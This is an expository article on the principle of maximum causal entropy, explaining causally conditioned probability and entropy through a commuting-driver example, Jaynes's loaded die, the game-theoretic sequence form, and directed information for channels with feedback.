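# Causally conditioned entropy and the principle of maximum causal entropy

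## Sequential choices, entropy and the maximum entropy principle

The principle of maximum causal entropy is a rule for modelling a sequence of choices when the modeller knows only some averages of those choices. Many ways of choosing will usually reproduce the averages, and the modeller picks the one that is most uncertain at each step, given what the chooser knew by then. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the principle. It has mainly been used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from a record of what it did. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described the method built on the principle as the most popular formulation of that problem at the time.

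The principle of maximum causal entropy draws on a standard notation for decisions under uncertainty and on the mathematics of entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

### Markov decision processes

A driver crosses a city every morning. At the first junction she chooses the bridge or the tunnel. The bridge leads into a traffic jam on half of mornings and the tunnel on a quarter, and she finds out whether there is a jam only after crossing. She then chooses the main road or a side street, and the trip ends.

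A state is the situation in which an agent chooses. Here the first state is the junction and the second is either "clear" or "jammed". An action is what the agent does in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. In this example, the chance of "jammed" is 1/2 after the bridge and 1/4 after the tunnel. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a number of steps and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. Many treatments add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but the examples here omit it. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

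A policy, π(a|s), gives the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action a, given what it knows at that step, here the state s. A trajectory is the record of one run. For two steps its probability is

P(trajectory) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂),

and longer runs only add more factors of the same two kinds. Suppose the driver takes the bridge half the time and, when she meets a jam, takes the side street four times in five. The trajectory "bridge, jammed, side street" then has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 4/5 = 1/5. The first and last of those numbers describe the driver and the middle one describes the city. Someone modelling the driver wants to estimate her numbers and take the city's as given.

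Features are quantities that an observer can compute from a state and an action. Two are enough for the driver example: tolls (1 if she takes the tunnel, otherwise 0) and side streets (1 if she takes one, otherwise 0). A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s,a) = θ · f(s,a), where θ is the list of weights and f is the list of features. With a weight of −2 on tolls and −1 on side streets, a trip through the tunnel and down a side street has a total reward of −3.

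### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that maximizes it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers a reward from a demonstrator's recorded choices, and a learner later acts on that reward. The observer and the learner are often the same system. Gleave and Toyer recommend inverse reinforcement learning for tasks such as walking or driving, which people do easily but would struggle to specify a reward for.

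Much work copies the demonstrator's actions directly, which is simpler than recovering a reward first. But a reward can carry over to situations the demonstrations don't cover. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for footsteps as a function of terrain features, and could then plan footsteps on different terrain.

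Feature matching is one way to make "behaves like the demonstrator" precise. It requires the modelled policy to produce the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations. If the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Two policies with equal totals therefore earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so the observer does not need to know the weights.

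Feature matching does not single out a policy. Suppose the record shows an average of 1/2 toll and 1/2 side street per trip. The three drivers below all fit this record. Each takes the tunnel half the time and so meets a jam on 3/8 of mornings.

| Driver | Side street when clear | Side street when jammed | Average tolls | Average side streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores traffic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
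| Avoids jams | 1/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stays in jams | 4/5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three average −1.5 per trip under the weights above, and they would also tie under any other weights on these two features.

Assuming that the demonstrator chose optimally does not help much either. The best policy is never to pay a toll if tolls have negative weight, and always to pay one if the weight is positive. The same holds for side streets. The observed averages of 1/2 are optimal only if both weights are zero, and under a reward of zero every policy is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues note that usually no optimal policy matches the demonstrated totals, while many random ones do.

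The reward itself is ambiguous in a similar way. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every weight never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer point out that other differences between candidate rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited, and the observer cannot resolve those from the record. They mention two remedies. The observer can ask people to compare outcomes, which takes them more mental effort, or keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of settling on one, which by 2022 had worked only in fairly simple environments.

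Better features also help. Counting "side streets taken in a jam" would distinguish the three drivers, whose averages are 3/16, 3/8 and 0. But in a problem with thousands of states, the observer will rarely have the data to estimate enough features to determine the whole policy, and so needs a rule for choosing among the policies that remain. The driver who ignores traffic seems like the natural default, because her behavior has no pattern that the record doesn't support. Making this intuition into a rule requires a measure of uncertainty.

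### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Four quantities from information theory recur throughout. Capital letters stand for random variables and log₂ for the logarithm to base 2.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average of minus the log of the probability of what happens. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits.
- Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty left in X, on average, once Y is known. If a friend reports a fair coin flip and gets it wrong one time in ten, the flip still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty after the report.
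- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the drop in uncertainty. The friend's report is worth 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It comes out the same with X and Y exchanged.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], measures how badly a distribution q stands in for p. It is 0.531 bits if p is the nine-in-ten coin and q the fair one, and 0.737 bits the other way round, so the order matters.

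The chain rule for entropy is H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). The uncertainty about X and Y together is the uncertainty about X plus the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the entropy of a long sequence into one term per step.

Information quantities here are in bits, but reward weights use natural logarithms, so a weight of θ multiplies relative probability by e^θ for each extra unit of the feature. Changing the logarithm's base multiplies every entropy by the same constant (one natural unit is about 1.443 bits). This would rescale the weights but never changes which distribution has the most entropy.

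### Jaynes's principle and the loaded die

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy in 1957. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) states that one should assign the probabilities that have the greatest entropy consistent with what one already knows. This knowledge, such as the value of an average, must be what Jaynes calls testable, meaning that there is a definite way to check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it.

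The standard illustration is a die that someone has thrown many times, reporting only that the mean number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw. Infinitely many distributions have a mean of 4.5. One of them gives four and five a probability of 1/2 each, but choosing it would rule out the other four faces without evidence.

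The maximum entropy answer can be worked out almost without calculus. Take any distribution with the right mean and move a little probability around: remove 2ε from face 3, and give ε to face 2 and ε to face 4. The total stays at 1 and the mean stays at 4.5, so the new distribution is also allowed. For tiny ε the entropy changes in proportion to 2 log p₃ − log p₂ − log p₄. If that were anything other than zero, moving probability in one direction or the other would raise the entropy. At the maximum, then, p₃² = p₂p₄. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each face must be more likely than the one before it by a constant ratio. Written with an exponential,

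p(i) = e^(λi) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean determines λ, the single unknown. At λ = 0 the die is fair, and the mean rises steadily towards 6 as λ increases, so exactly one value gives 4.5. That value is about 0.371, which makes each face 1.449 times as likely as the next lower one. *Maximum Entropy*, a set of lecture slides from the Dutch research institute CWI, gives the resulting probabilities, which round to 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die and 1 for the die that rolls only fours and fives.

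The solution has the same form when several averages are known. Jaynes gives it as p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x)) / Z, with one weight for each average that the distribution has to match. Inferring a reward became an entropy problem because the sum in the exponent has the form of a linear reward, so the weights that make the feature totals match can also serve as reward weights.

Jaynes justifies the maximum entropy answer with a counting argument. Over M throws, the number of possible sequences with a given set of face frequencies grows roughly as 2^(MH), where H is the entropy of those frequencies in bits. Sequences with frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution therefore outnumber sequences of equal fours and fives by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(1.33M). If the mean is the only constraint, nearly all the sequences that satisfy it have frequencies close to the maximum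 entropy distribution.

Another way to defend the principle is to treat prediction as a game. A forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses −log₂ p bits, and an adversary picks the true distribution from those with mean 4.5. The maximum entropy forecaster gives face i probability e^(λi)/Z. The negative log of this is linear in i, so its average depends only on the mean, and the forecaster loses 2.33 bits on average whatever the adversary picks. Any other forecaster loses more on average if the adversary picks the maximum entropy distribution. The principle therefore minimises the worst-case average loss, at least under this scoring rule.

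The maximum entropy distribution may still be wrong. The real die could be the one that shows only fours and fives, and the CWI slides accordingly treat the maximum entropy distribution as a first, rather wild guess, without claiming that it is optimal under other ways of scoring. Jaynes accepts this and adds that if the predictions keep failing, the modeller has left out a constraint, and the pattern of failure is a clue to what it is. In the driving example, an observer who records only tolls and side streets will model a driver who ignores traffic, even if the real driver avoids every jam. The remedy is to add traffic as a feature.

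### Side information that arrives too late

Often the modeller wants to predict one set of variables, Y, from another set, X, without modelling X at all. X is then side information. The natural move is to maximise the conditional entropy H(Y|X) while matching features of the two together, and the solution is again exponential:

P(y|x) = exp(θ · F(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here F(x,y) is the list of feature totals and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each x. This model is a conditional random field. Ziebart and colleagues report its success in recognition, segmentation and classification, and call it a preferred tool in natural language processing. It suits tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence by part of speech, because the whole sentence is available before labelling starts and a good labeller should use later words to label earlier ones. In "The old man the boats",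 for example, a reader can't tell that "man" is a verb until they have read on.

The driver has no such page. If her actions are Y and the states are X, the conditional model predicts her choice at the first junction from a list of states that includes traffic she has yet to meet. Suppose she takes the bridge on half of all mornings, but on 2/3 of the mornings with a jam and only 2/5 of the clear ones. The last two figures are correct statistics of the record, but they don't describe how she chooses, since at the junction she doesn't know whether there will be a jam. The jam is partly a result of her taking the bridge, and conditioning on it treats that result as a reason for her choice.

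Ziebart and colleagues consider conditional maximum entropy ill-suited to such settings because it assumes that all the side information is available at the outset, while an agent in an uncertain world learns each new state only after acting. They instead make each action depend only on the states revealed so far and the earlier actions, and maximise the entropy of the choices under that restriction.

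## How to write a probability that conditions only on what is already known

Suppose that one morning the driver takes the bridge, meets a jam and turns into the side street. To find the probability of her two choices, we first list the variables in the order she learns them: the junction S₁, the route A₁, the traffic S₂ and the street A₂. The traffic comes after the route even if the jam formed before she left home, because she learns of it only after choosing the route. At each action she knows everything earlier in the list, so she chooses A₁ knowing only S₁, which is the same every morning, and A₂ knowing S₁, A₁ and S₂. We then multiply the probabilities of the actions, each given what she knew. With the earlier probabilities of 1/2 for the bridge and 4/5 for the side street in a jam, the result is 1/2 · 4/5 = 2/5.

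This product is the causally conditioned probability of the actions given the states. Over n steps it is

P(A||S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁),

where ∏ₜ stands for the product over the steps t = 1 to n. The information theorist Gerhard Kramer developed the double-bar notation in 1998, in work on communication channels whose sender gets feedback about what arrived.

The states have a similar product, with a lag of one step in the actions:

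P(S||A delayed) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The lag exists because the driver sees state t before she takes action t. For the morning above, this product is 1/2, the chance of a jam after the bridge.

Ordinary conditioning on the whole state sequence looks almost the same as P(A||S):

P(A|S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₁…sₙ, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The only change is that the states run up to n instead of t. The driver's first factor is therefore the probability that she took the bridge given that there was a jam, which is 2/3, and the product is 2/3 · 4/5 = 8/15.

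### Putting the joint distribution together

The chain rule of probability splits a joint distribution into one factor per variable, each given all the earlier ones. In the order s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, the factors alternate between states and actions. Collecting the action factors gives P(A||S), and collecting the state factors gives P(S||A delayed), so

P(A,S) = P(A||S) · P(S||A delayed).

This is an identity, so it holds for any driver and any city. For the morning with the jam, it gives 2/5 · 1/2 = 1/5, the trajectory probability found earlier.

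Replacing the first factor with P(A|S) gives 8/15 · 1/2 = 4/15, which is too large. These products sum to 16/15 over all possible mornings, so they don't form a probability distribution. They count the link between the bridge and the jam twice, because the city's factor already makes a jam more likely after the bridge, and P(A|S) then makes the bridge more likely given a jam. P(A|S) should instead be multiplied by the unconditional probability of the states, P(S). A jam occurs on 3/8 of mornings, and 8/15 · 3/8 is again 1/5.

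Any policy of the form P(A||S) can be multiplied by any dynamics of the form P(S||A delayed), and the products will sum to 1 over all state and action sequences. We can show this by summing over one variable at a time, working backward. The last action appears in only one factor, which sums to 1 over the possible actions. The last state then appears in only one remaining factor, and so on back to the start. This argument fails for P(A|S), because s₂ appears both in the probability of a₁ and in its own probability.

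An observer can therefore estimate one factor and take the other from elsewhere. Ziebart and colleagues estimate the policy and treat the dynamics as given. In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart treat the policy that controls a machine as known and estimate how the machine responds. They do this by maximising the causally conditioned entropy of the observations given the earlier control actions.

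Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directed Information* that causal and ordinary conditioning coincide if each predicted variable is independent of everything later, given what came before it. It is enough that the later states carry no further information about the present action. If the chance of a jam were 1/4 on both routes, the driver would have taken the bridge on half of the jammed mornings and half of the clear ones, and both formulas would give 1/2 for her first choice.

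The lag belongs to whichever sequence moves first within a step. In the driver's case the state comes first. In a communication channel the sender transmits a symbol and the receiver then gets an output, so the symbols depend on delayed outputs and the outputs depend on undelayed symbols. Permuter and Weissman (2007), in *Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel with and without Feedback*, define causal conditioning for a lag of any number of steps, and simply leave out variables whose index would fall before the start. They also extend the identity to a third sequence. If a radio bulletin R opens each step, for example, then

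P(A,S||R) = P(A||S,R) · P(S||A delayed, R).

### A two-step example

A smaller example shows the difference between the two kinds of conditioning. The first action A₁ is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The state S₂ equals A₁ with probability 0.9 and 1 − A₁ otherwise. The second action A₂ copies S₂. S₁ is constant, so we can leave it out. Only four sequences can occur.

| A₁ | S₂ | A₂ | Actions, causally conditioned | Actions, ordinary conditioning | State given A₁ | Joint probability |
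|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The causally conditioned column is 0.5 in every row because the coin is fair and S₂ determines A₂. Multiplying this column by the state column gives each row's joint probability. Multiplying the ordinary column by the state column gives 0.81, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, which add up to 1.64.

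In both action columns, the entries for each value of S₂ add up to 1, so both are proper conditional distributions. The ordinary column gives probabilities about the past, such as the probability that the coin had landed 0 given that S₂ turned out to be 0.

### Causal entropy

Causal entropy, short for causally conditioned entropy, is the average of minus the log of the causally conditioned probability:

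H(A||S) = E[−log₂ P(A||S)].

E stands for the expected value over both actions and states. Causal entropy therefore depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, because the dynamics determine how often the chooser reaches each situation. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so causal entropy splits into one conditional entropy per action:

H(A||S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

Each term of the causal entropy is the uncertainty about one action just before the chooser takes it. For each of the three drivers who fit the same record of tolls and side streets, the route contributes 1 bit. For the driver who ignores traffic, the street contributes another bit, for a total of 2 bits. The other two drivers' choice of street is predictable in jams and has 0.722 bits of uncertainty on clear mornings. Clear mornings are 5/8 of all mornings, so the street contributes 0.451 bits, for a total of 1.451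 bits for each driver. Two choices between two options can have at most 2 bits of entropy, so the principle of maximum causal entropy selects the driver who ignores traffic.

Causal entropy has a chain rule, and the proof takes one line. Take minus the log of both sides of P(A,S) = P(A||S) · P(S||A delayed), then average over the joint distribution:

H(A,S) = H(A||S) + H(S||A delayed).

In the coin example, P(A||S) is 1/2 for every outcome, so H(A||S) is 1 bit. P(S||A delayed) is 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The negative base-2 logs of these probabilities are 0.152 and 3.322, and H(S||A delayed) is their weighted average, 0.469 bits. The joint entropy is 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, which also follows from the last column of the table.

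The ordinary conditional entropy H(A|S) is only 0.469 bits, because S₂ reveals most of the coin flip. The joint entropy is H(S) + H(A|S) = 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits. Adding H(A|S) to H(S||A delayed) instead would give 0.938 bits, which is 0.531 bits too low.

H(A|S) can never exceed H(A||S). Tsur and colleagues prove this by comparing the two entropies step by step. Both contain a term for the uncertainty about Aₜ given the earlier actions and the states up to t, but in H(A|S) the term also conditions on the states after t. Extra conditioning cannot raise entropy on average, since the drop in uncertainty is a mutual information, which is never negative. So

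H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₙ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

at every step, and adding up the steps gives H(A||S) ≥ H(A|S). The two are equal only if the later states tell nothing more about any action. The gap is the directed information from the earlier actions to the states, a measure of how much the actions reduce uncertainty about the states as both unfold.

The inequality also explains why the faulty product of P(A|S) and P(S||A delayed) summed to more than 1 in both examples. The sum equals the expected value of P(A|S) / P(A||S). The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, and the average log of this ratio is the entropy gap, H(A||S) − H(A|S). The sum is therefore at least 2 to the power of the gap in bits, so it exceeds 1 whenever the gap is positive. In the coin example, this bound is 2^0.531, or about 1.44, and the actual sum is 1.64.

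### Linear constraints and the sequence form

A modeller can also work in the other direction, starting from a table of numbers q(a,s), one for each action sequence and state sequence, and checking whether some policy could have produced it. Permuter, Asnani and Weissman (2013), in *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback*, prove a criterion for the inputs of a channel given its delayed outputs. With the time order adapted to actions and states, the same argument shows that q is a causally conditioned distribution exactly when it meets these conditions:

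- No entry is negative.
- For each state sequence, the entries add up to 1 over all action sequences.
- For each step t, the sum of the entries over all actions after t does not depend on the states after t.

Every policy meets the last condition because the factors for its later actions sum to 1. Only the first t factors remain, and they contain no later states.

For the converse, let γₜ be the sum of q over the actions after t, with γ₀ = 1. This sum depends only on the actions and states up to t. We define the probability of action t, given what came before, as γₜ/γₜ₋₁. These ratios are never negative and sum to 1 over the possible actions at t. Their product is γₙ/γ₀ = q, because the intermediate terms cancel. If γₜ₋₁ is zero, the chooser never reaches that situation, so we can choose any probabilities for action t.

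The table of P(A|S) in the coin example fails this test. For A₁ = 0, the sum over A₂ is 0.9 if S₂ is 0 and 0.1 if S₂ is 1. To produce these numbers, someone would have to see S₂ before flipping the coin. The corresponding sums for P(A||S) are both 0.5.

The constraint removes one free parameter. An arbitrary conditional distribution for two binary actions given a binary state has six, three for each value of the state. A policy has five, one for A₁ and four for A₂ (one for each combination of values of A₁ and S₂).

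All these conditions are linear equations and inequalities in q, so the allowed tables form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Expected feature totals are linear in q too. With the dynamics given, the expected total of a feature F is

Σ q(a,s) · P(s||a delayed) · F(a,s),

where the sum runs over all action and state sequences. In terms of per-step probabilities, the same total would contain products of unknowns. Feature matching thus becomes a set of linear equations once the modeller treats the entries of q as the unknowns.

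Averaging two policies shows the difference. Suppose one driver always takes the tunnel and then the main road, while another always takes the bridge and then the side street. Each would take her usual street even on the other route. Averaging their tables entry by entry gives a driver who flips a coin each morning to decide which of them to imitate. She takes the bridge and then the side street half the time, and each of her expected feature totals is the average of theirs. Averaging the per-step probabilities instead gives a driver who chooses route and street independently, so she takes the bridge and then the side street only a quarter of the time.

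Game theorists had arrived at the same description while studying games that unfold as a tree of moves. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) proposed the "sequence form" for these games, which replaces complete strategies with sequences of a player's own choices and the probabilities of playing them. *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) credits Romanovskii with an equivalent construction from 1962 that English-speaking researchers had long overlooked.

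Write x for the product of the driver's own choice probabilities along a sequence, starting with 1 for the empty sequence. Her constraints are then

x(bridge) + x(tunnel) = 1,

x(bridge, clear, main) + x(bridge, clear, side) = x(bridge),

x(bridge, jammed, main) + x(bridge, jammed, side) = x(bridge),

and two more like the last pair for the tunnel. The words "clear" and "jammed" show only where she makes the choice, and the probability of the traffic is not part of x. Both sums for the bridge equal the same x(bridge), so the traffic cannot change how often she took the bridge in the first place. This is the condition on later states again. The sequence form includes the partial sums γ as variables in their own right, which is why each equation is so short.

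The sequence form requires perfect recall, which means that all relevant information available at earlier decisions remains available at later ones. Von Stengel and colleagues state this in terms of the game tree, requiring that if a player cannot tell two positions apart, she made the same choices on the way to both. P(A||S) meets this requirement because each action may depend on all the earlier states and actions.

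The sequence form appealed to game theorists mainly because of its size. A complete strategy specifies a choice for every situation that could arise, so the number of strategies grows very quickly with the size of the game. With five binary actions and a binary state between each pair, there are 2³¹ strategies, about 2.1 billion, even after merging those that differ only in situations they never reach. The sequence form has 683 sequences, counting the empty one. In their experiments, von Stengel and colleagues found that only the sequence form was practical for larger games. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but in proportion to the size of the game tree.

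### Errors in the time order

Mistakes in applying P(A||S) usually come from the data and the indexing, and some of them leave perfectly respectable-looking probabilities behind.

Suppose a log puts each action on the same row as the state that followed it, so that row 1 of the coin example contains A₁ and S₂. An analyst who uses the row number as the time index will condition A₁ on its own result and calculate the coin flip's entropy as 0.469 bits instead of 1. If the analyst instead shifts the states one step too late, A₂ is no longer conditioned on S₂. The first action then has the correct entropy of 1 bit, but the second appears to have 0.469 bits when it should have none. The resulting policy is to repeat A₁ nine times in ten, although the chooser is actually copying S₂.

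Exactly one of the two factors must have a lag. If neither has one, the products in the coin example add up to 2, so the error is easy to find. If both have one, the products add up to 1 and the error can go unnoticed, but the resulting distribution gives an 18% chance that A₂ differs from S₂, which never happens. Specialists also make mistakes with the lag. Chen and Ziebart, for example, define the dynamics of their machine as depending on control actions up to the previous step, but a few lines later write them as depending on actions up to the present one. The second version, read literally, would make each observation depend on the control action taken in response to it. Their definition of the entropy has the correct lag, so the slip seems to be only in the notation.

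A different problem arises when an analyst treats a state recorded after the action as if it were known beforehand. Suppose the driver's trip log has one line per trip, with a traffic column that she fills in on arrival. If a model of her first choice takes this column as an input, the jam will appear to be a reason for taking the bridge. In the coin example, a model given S₂ predicts A₁ correctly 90% of the time, but a forecast made before the flip would be right only half the time. Testing the model on held-out trips from the same log won't reveal the error, because those trips have the same column. A safer log records when the chooser learned each value, so the analyst can exclude anything she learned after acting.

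Features can depend on the future less visibly, because in a table they can look like ordinary descriptions of the present state. Smoothing a recorded position by averaging it with the positions just before and after uses a point the traveller had not yet reached. "Time remaining until arrival" and speed as a fraction of the trip's average both depend on the entire rest of the trip.

A feature total may still count events from the whole trip, including jams met after the first junction, because the modeller needs it only to match an average. In the general solution that Ziebart and colleagues derive, the probability of an action depends on the expected feature total given the present state and that action. The driver's first choice may therefore depend on how often jams follow each route, but not on whether there is a jam today.

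The linear constraints can be used to check whether a fitted policy's earlier actions depend on later states. If summing the policy's table of probabilities over the later actions gives a result that changes with the later states, the policy fails. The check applies to the policy and not to the raw record, where how often the bridge was taken does differ between jammed and clear mornings. It also does not detect a policy that ignores something the chooser did know, so a policy that predicts A₂ without S₂ will pass.

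## Directed information and channels with feedback

Causal conditioning arose in communication engineering, from the question of how much information a noisy channel can carry when the sender sees what has arrived so far. A channel turns an input symbol into an output symbol with known probabilities, such as a line that flips each bit with probability 0.1. Its capacity is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit messages while making the chance of a misread message arbitrarily small by using long enough blocks of symbols.

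In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out the capacity of memoryless channels, in which each output depends only on the current input. The capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that the sender can achieve by choosing the input distribution. For the line that flips one bit in ten, the best choice is to send 0 and 1 with equal probability, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits per use, the same as the value of the friend's report of a coin flip. Shannon later showed that feedback doesn't change the capacity of a memoryless channel, although Tsur and colleagues point out that it allows much simpler codes. In a channel with memory, earlier symbols affect later outputs, and feedback can raise the capacity.

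A sender with feedback is in the same position as the driver, since she chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. If X is the sequence of inputs and Y is the sequence of outputs, her policy is P(X||Y delayed) and the channel is P(Y||X).

### A dead line with 999 bits of mutual information

Suppose the line is dead, and the receiver's equipment produces a fair coin flip at each use whatever the sender does. The sender sees each flip and sends it as her next input. Her first input is always 0. If the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, her inputs are 0, 1, 0, 0.

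After n uses, the inputs contain n − 1 fair coin flips, so H(X) is n − 1 bits. The outputs determine the inputs, so H(X|Y) is zero and the mutual information is also n − 1 bits. For large n, this is almost one bit per use, which is what a perfect line would carry, even though the receiver has learned nothing from the sender.

Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, trace the trouble to the way mutual information splits up over time:

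I(X;Y) = Σₜ I(X₁…Xₙ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁).

Each term is a conditional mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one output, Yₜ, from learning all the inputs, given the earlier outputs. With feedback, those inputs include ones the sender chose after seeing Yₜ, which can reveal Yₜ because they depend on it. Tatikonda and Mitter quote the information theorist James Massey's remark that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity."

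Directed information leaves out the later inputs:

I(X→Y) = Σₜ I(X₁…Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁).

On the dead line, every coin flip is independent of everything before it, so every term is zero.

Each term is also a difference between two entropies, the uncertainty about Yₜ given the earlier outputs and the uncertainty that remains after adding the inputs up to t. Summing the first of these over all steps gives H(Y), by the chain rule. Summing the second gives the causal entropy of the outputs. Therefore

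I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y||X).

Directed information, H(Y) − H(Y||X), differs from mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), only in using causal instead of ordinary conditioning. Since H(Y||X) is never less than H(Y|X), directed information is never more than mutual information. It is also never negative, and it is zero only if, at every step, the inputs so far give no information about the next output beyond what the earlier outputs give.

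We can check that this is the right quantity by bringing in the message, M. Suppose the sender chooses each input from M and the outputs so far, without any randomness of her own. The receiver's information about the message is

I(M;Y) = Σₜ I(M ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁).

Given the earlier outputs, M determines all the inputs up to time t. Yₜ depends only on those inputs and the earlier outputs, so M provides no further information about Yₜ once they are known. Each term therefore equals the matching term of the directed information, and I(M;Y) = I(X→Y). The sender on the dead line ignores her message, and both quantities are zero.

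### From Marko to Kramer

Tsur and colleagues credit the idea to Hans Marko, who published a theory of two-way communication in German in 1966 and in English in 1973. He considered two parties to a conversation, each producing a sequence of symbols, and compared the uncertainty about one party's next symbol given only its own past with the uncertainty given both pasts. He called the difference directed transinformation, which is the information that party received from the other, and he called the remaining uncertainty its "free" information. He applied the theory to recorded actions of two monkeys and distinguished two patterns of behaviour. In the "dictator" pattern, one monkey produced more free information than its partner and also transmitted more to it. In the "hero" pattern, the monkeys produced about equal amounts of free information, but one still had more influence on the other.

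Massey introduced the name "directed information" and the present definition in 1990. Marko's measure is a long-run rate that counts only the other party's past, whereas Massey's is a sum over a finite sequence and includes the current input, because that input affects the output that follows it. Massey also proved that no code with feedback can communicate reliably at a rate above the largest directed information per channel use. This set an upper bound on capacity but did not show that any code could reach it.

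In 1998, Kramer introduced causal conditioning, which lets us write Massey's sum as a difference of two entropies. He used causal conditioning to prove capacity theorems for networks of memoryless channels, including the two-way channel, where each party's transmissions also serve as feedback for the other's.

Tatikonda and Mitter extended the theory to a single sender using a channel with memory. A sender without feedback assigns each message a codeword, a fixed string of inputs. With feedback, she needs what they call a code-function, a rule that gives the next input for every possible history of outputs. She never needs to revise the rule once she has picked it, so the rules can serve as the inputs of a new channel without feedback. Ordinary mutual information applies to this new channel.

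The difficulty is the number of rules, which is 2³¹ for five uses of a channel with binary inputs and outputs, the same as the number of strategies in the five-move game described earlier. Tatikonda and Mitter avoid listing the rules by showing how a distribution over them translates into a causally conditioned distribution over inputs. The mutual information between rules and outputs then becomes the directed information from inputs to outputs. The sequence form similarly lets game theorists avoid listing complete strategies.

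### The feedback capacity formula

The capacity with feedback is

C = lim (1/n) · max I(X→Y),

where the limit is over longer and longer blocks of n uses, and the maximum is over all causally conditioned input distributions P(X||Y delayed).

Tsur and colleagues state this for finite-state channels, which have finitely many inputs, outputs and internal states. The state summarises everything about the past that affects the next output. The channel must also be strongly connected, meaning that for any two states, some choice of inputs gives a positive probability of getting from one to the other in a finite number of steps. Otherwise the channel could start in a bad state and stay there whatever the sender does. The formula also assumes that the sender receives an exact copy of each output before choosing the next input. If the copy arrives later, the maximum is over policies with a correspondingly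 longer lag. Tatikonda and Mitter do not cover noisy feedback.

The maximum is taken over P(X||Y delayed) because the sender controls this factor of the joint distribution. The channel determines the other factor, P(Y||X). Maximising over P(X|Y) instead would let an input depend on outputs that have yet to arrive. Tatikonda and Mitter note that the receiver uses P(X|Y) to decode the message after the last output. Maximising over P(X) alone would prevent the sender from using the feedback.

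The binary Ising channel has a very short memory: it outputs either the current input bit or the previous one, each with probability 1/2. A sender without feedback can send every bit twice. The second output of each pair is then always correct, because the current and previous bits are the same, so she transmits half a bit per channel use.

With feedback, the sender can skip the repetition when the output shows that the new bit arrived. Suppose the receiver already knows that the previous bit was 0, and the sender transmits the next bit. If the output is 1, it must be the new bit, and the sender, who sees the same output, moves on. If the output is 0, the receiver can't tell which bit arrived, so the sender repeats the new one. One use is enough if the new bit differs from the old one and the channel delivers it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is therefore 1.75 uses per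 bit, for a rate of 0.571 bits per use.

She can do slightly better by encoding her messages so that bits tend to alternate. If each new bit equals the previous one with probability p, it carries H(p) bits, the entropy of a coin with bias p, and takes (3 + p)/2 uses on average. The rate is 2H(p)/(3 + p), which peaks at about 0.5755 when p is about 0.450. Tsur and colleagues give the same expression for the feedback capacity, so no scheme can do better. Whether the sender resends a bit depends on the last output, so a distribution over inputs alone cannot describe this scheme.

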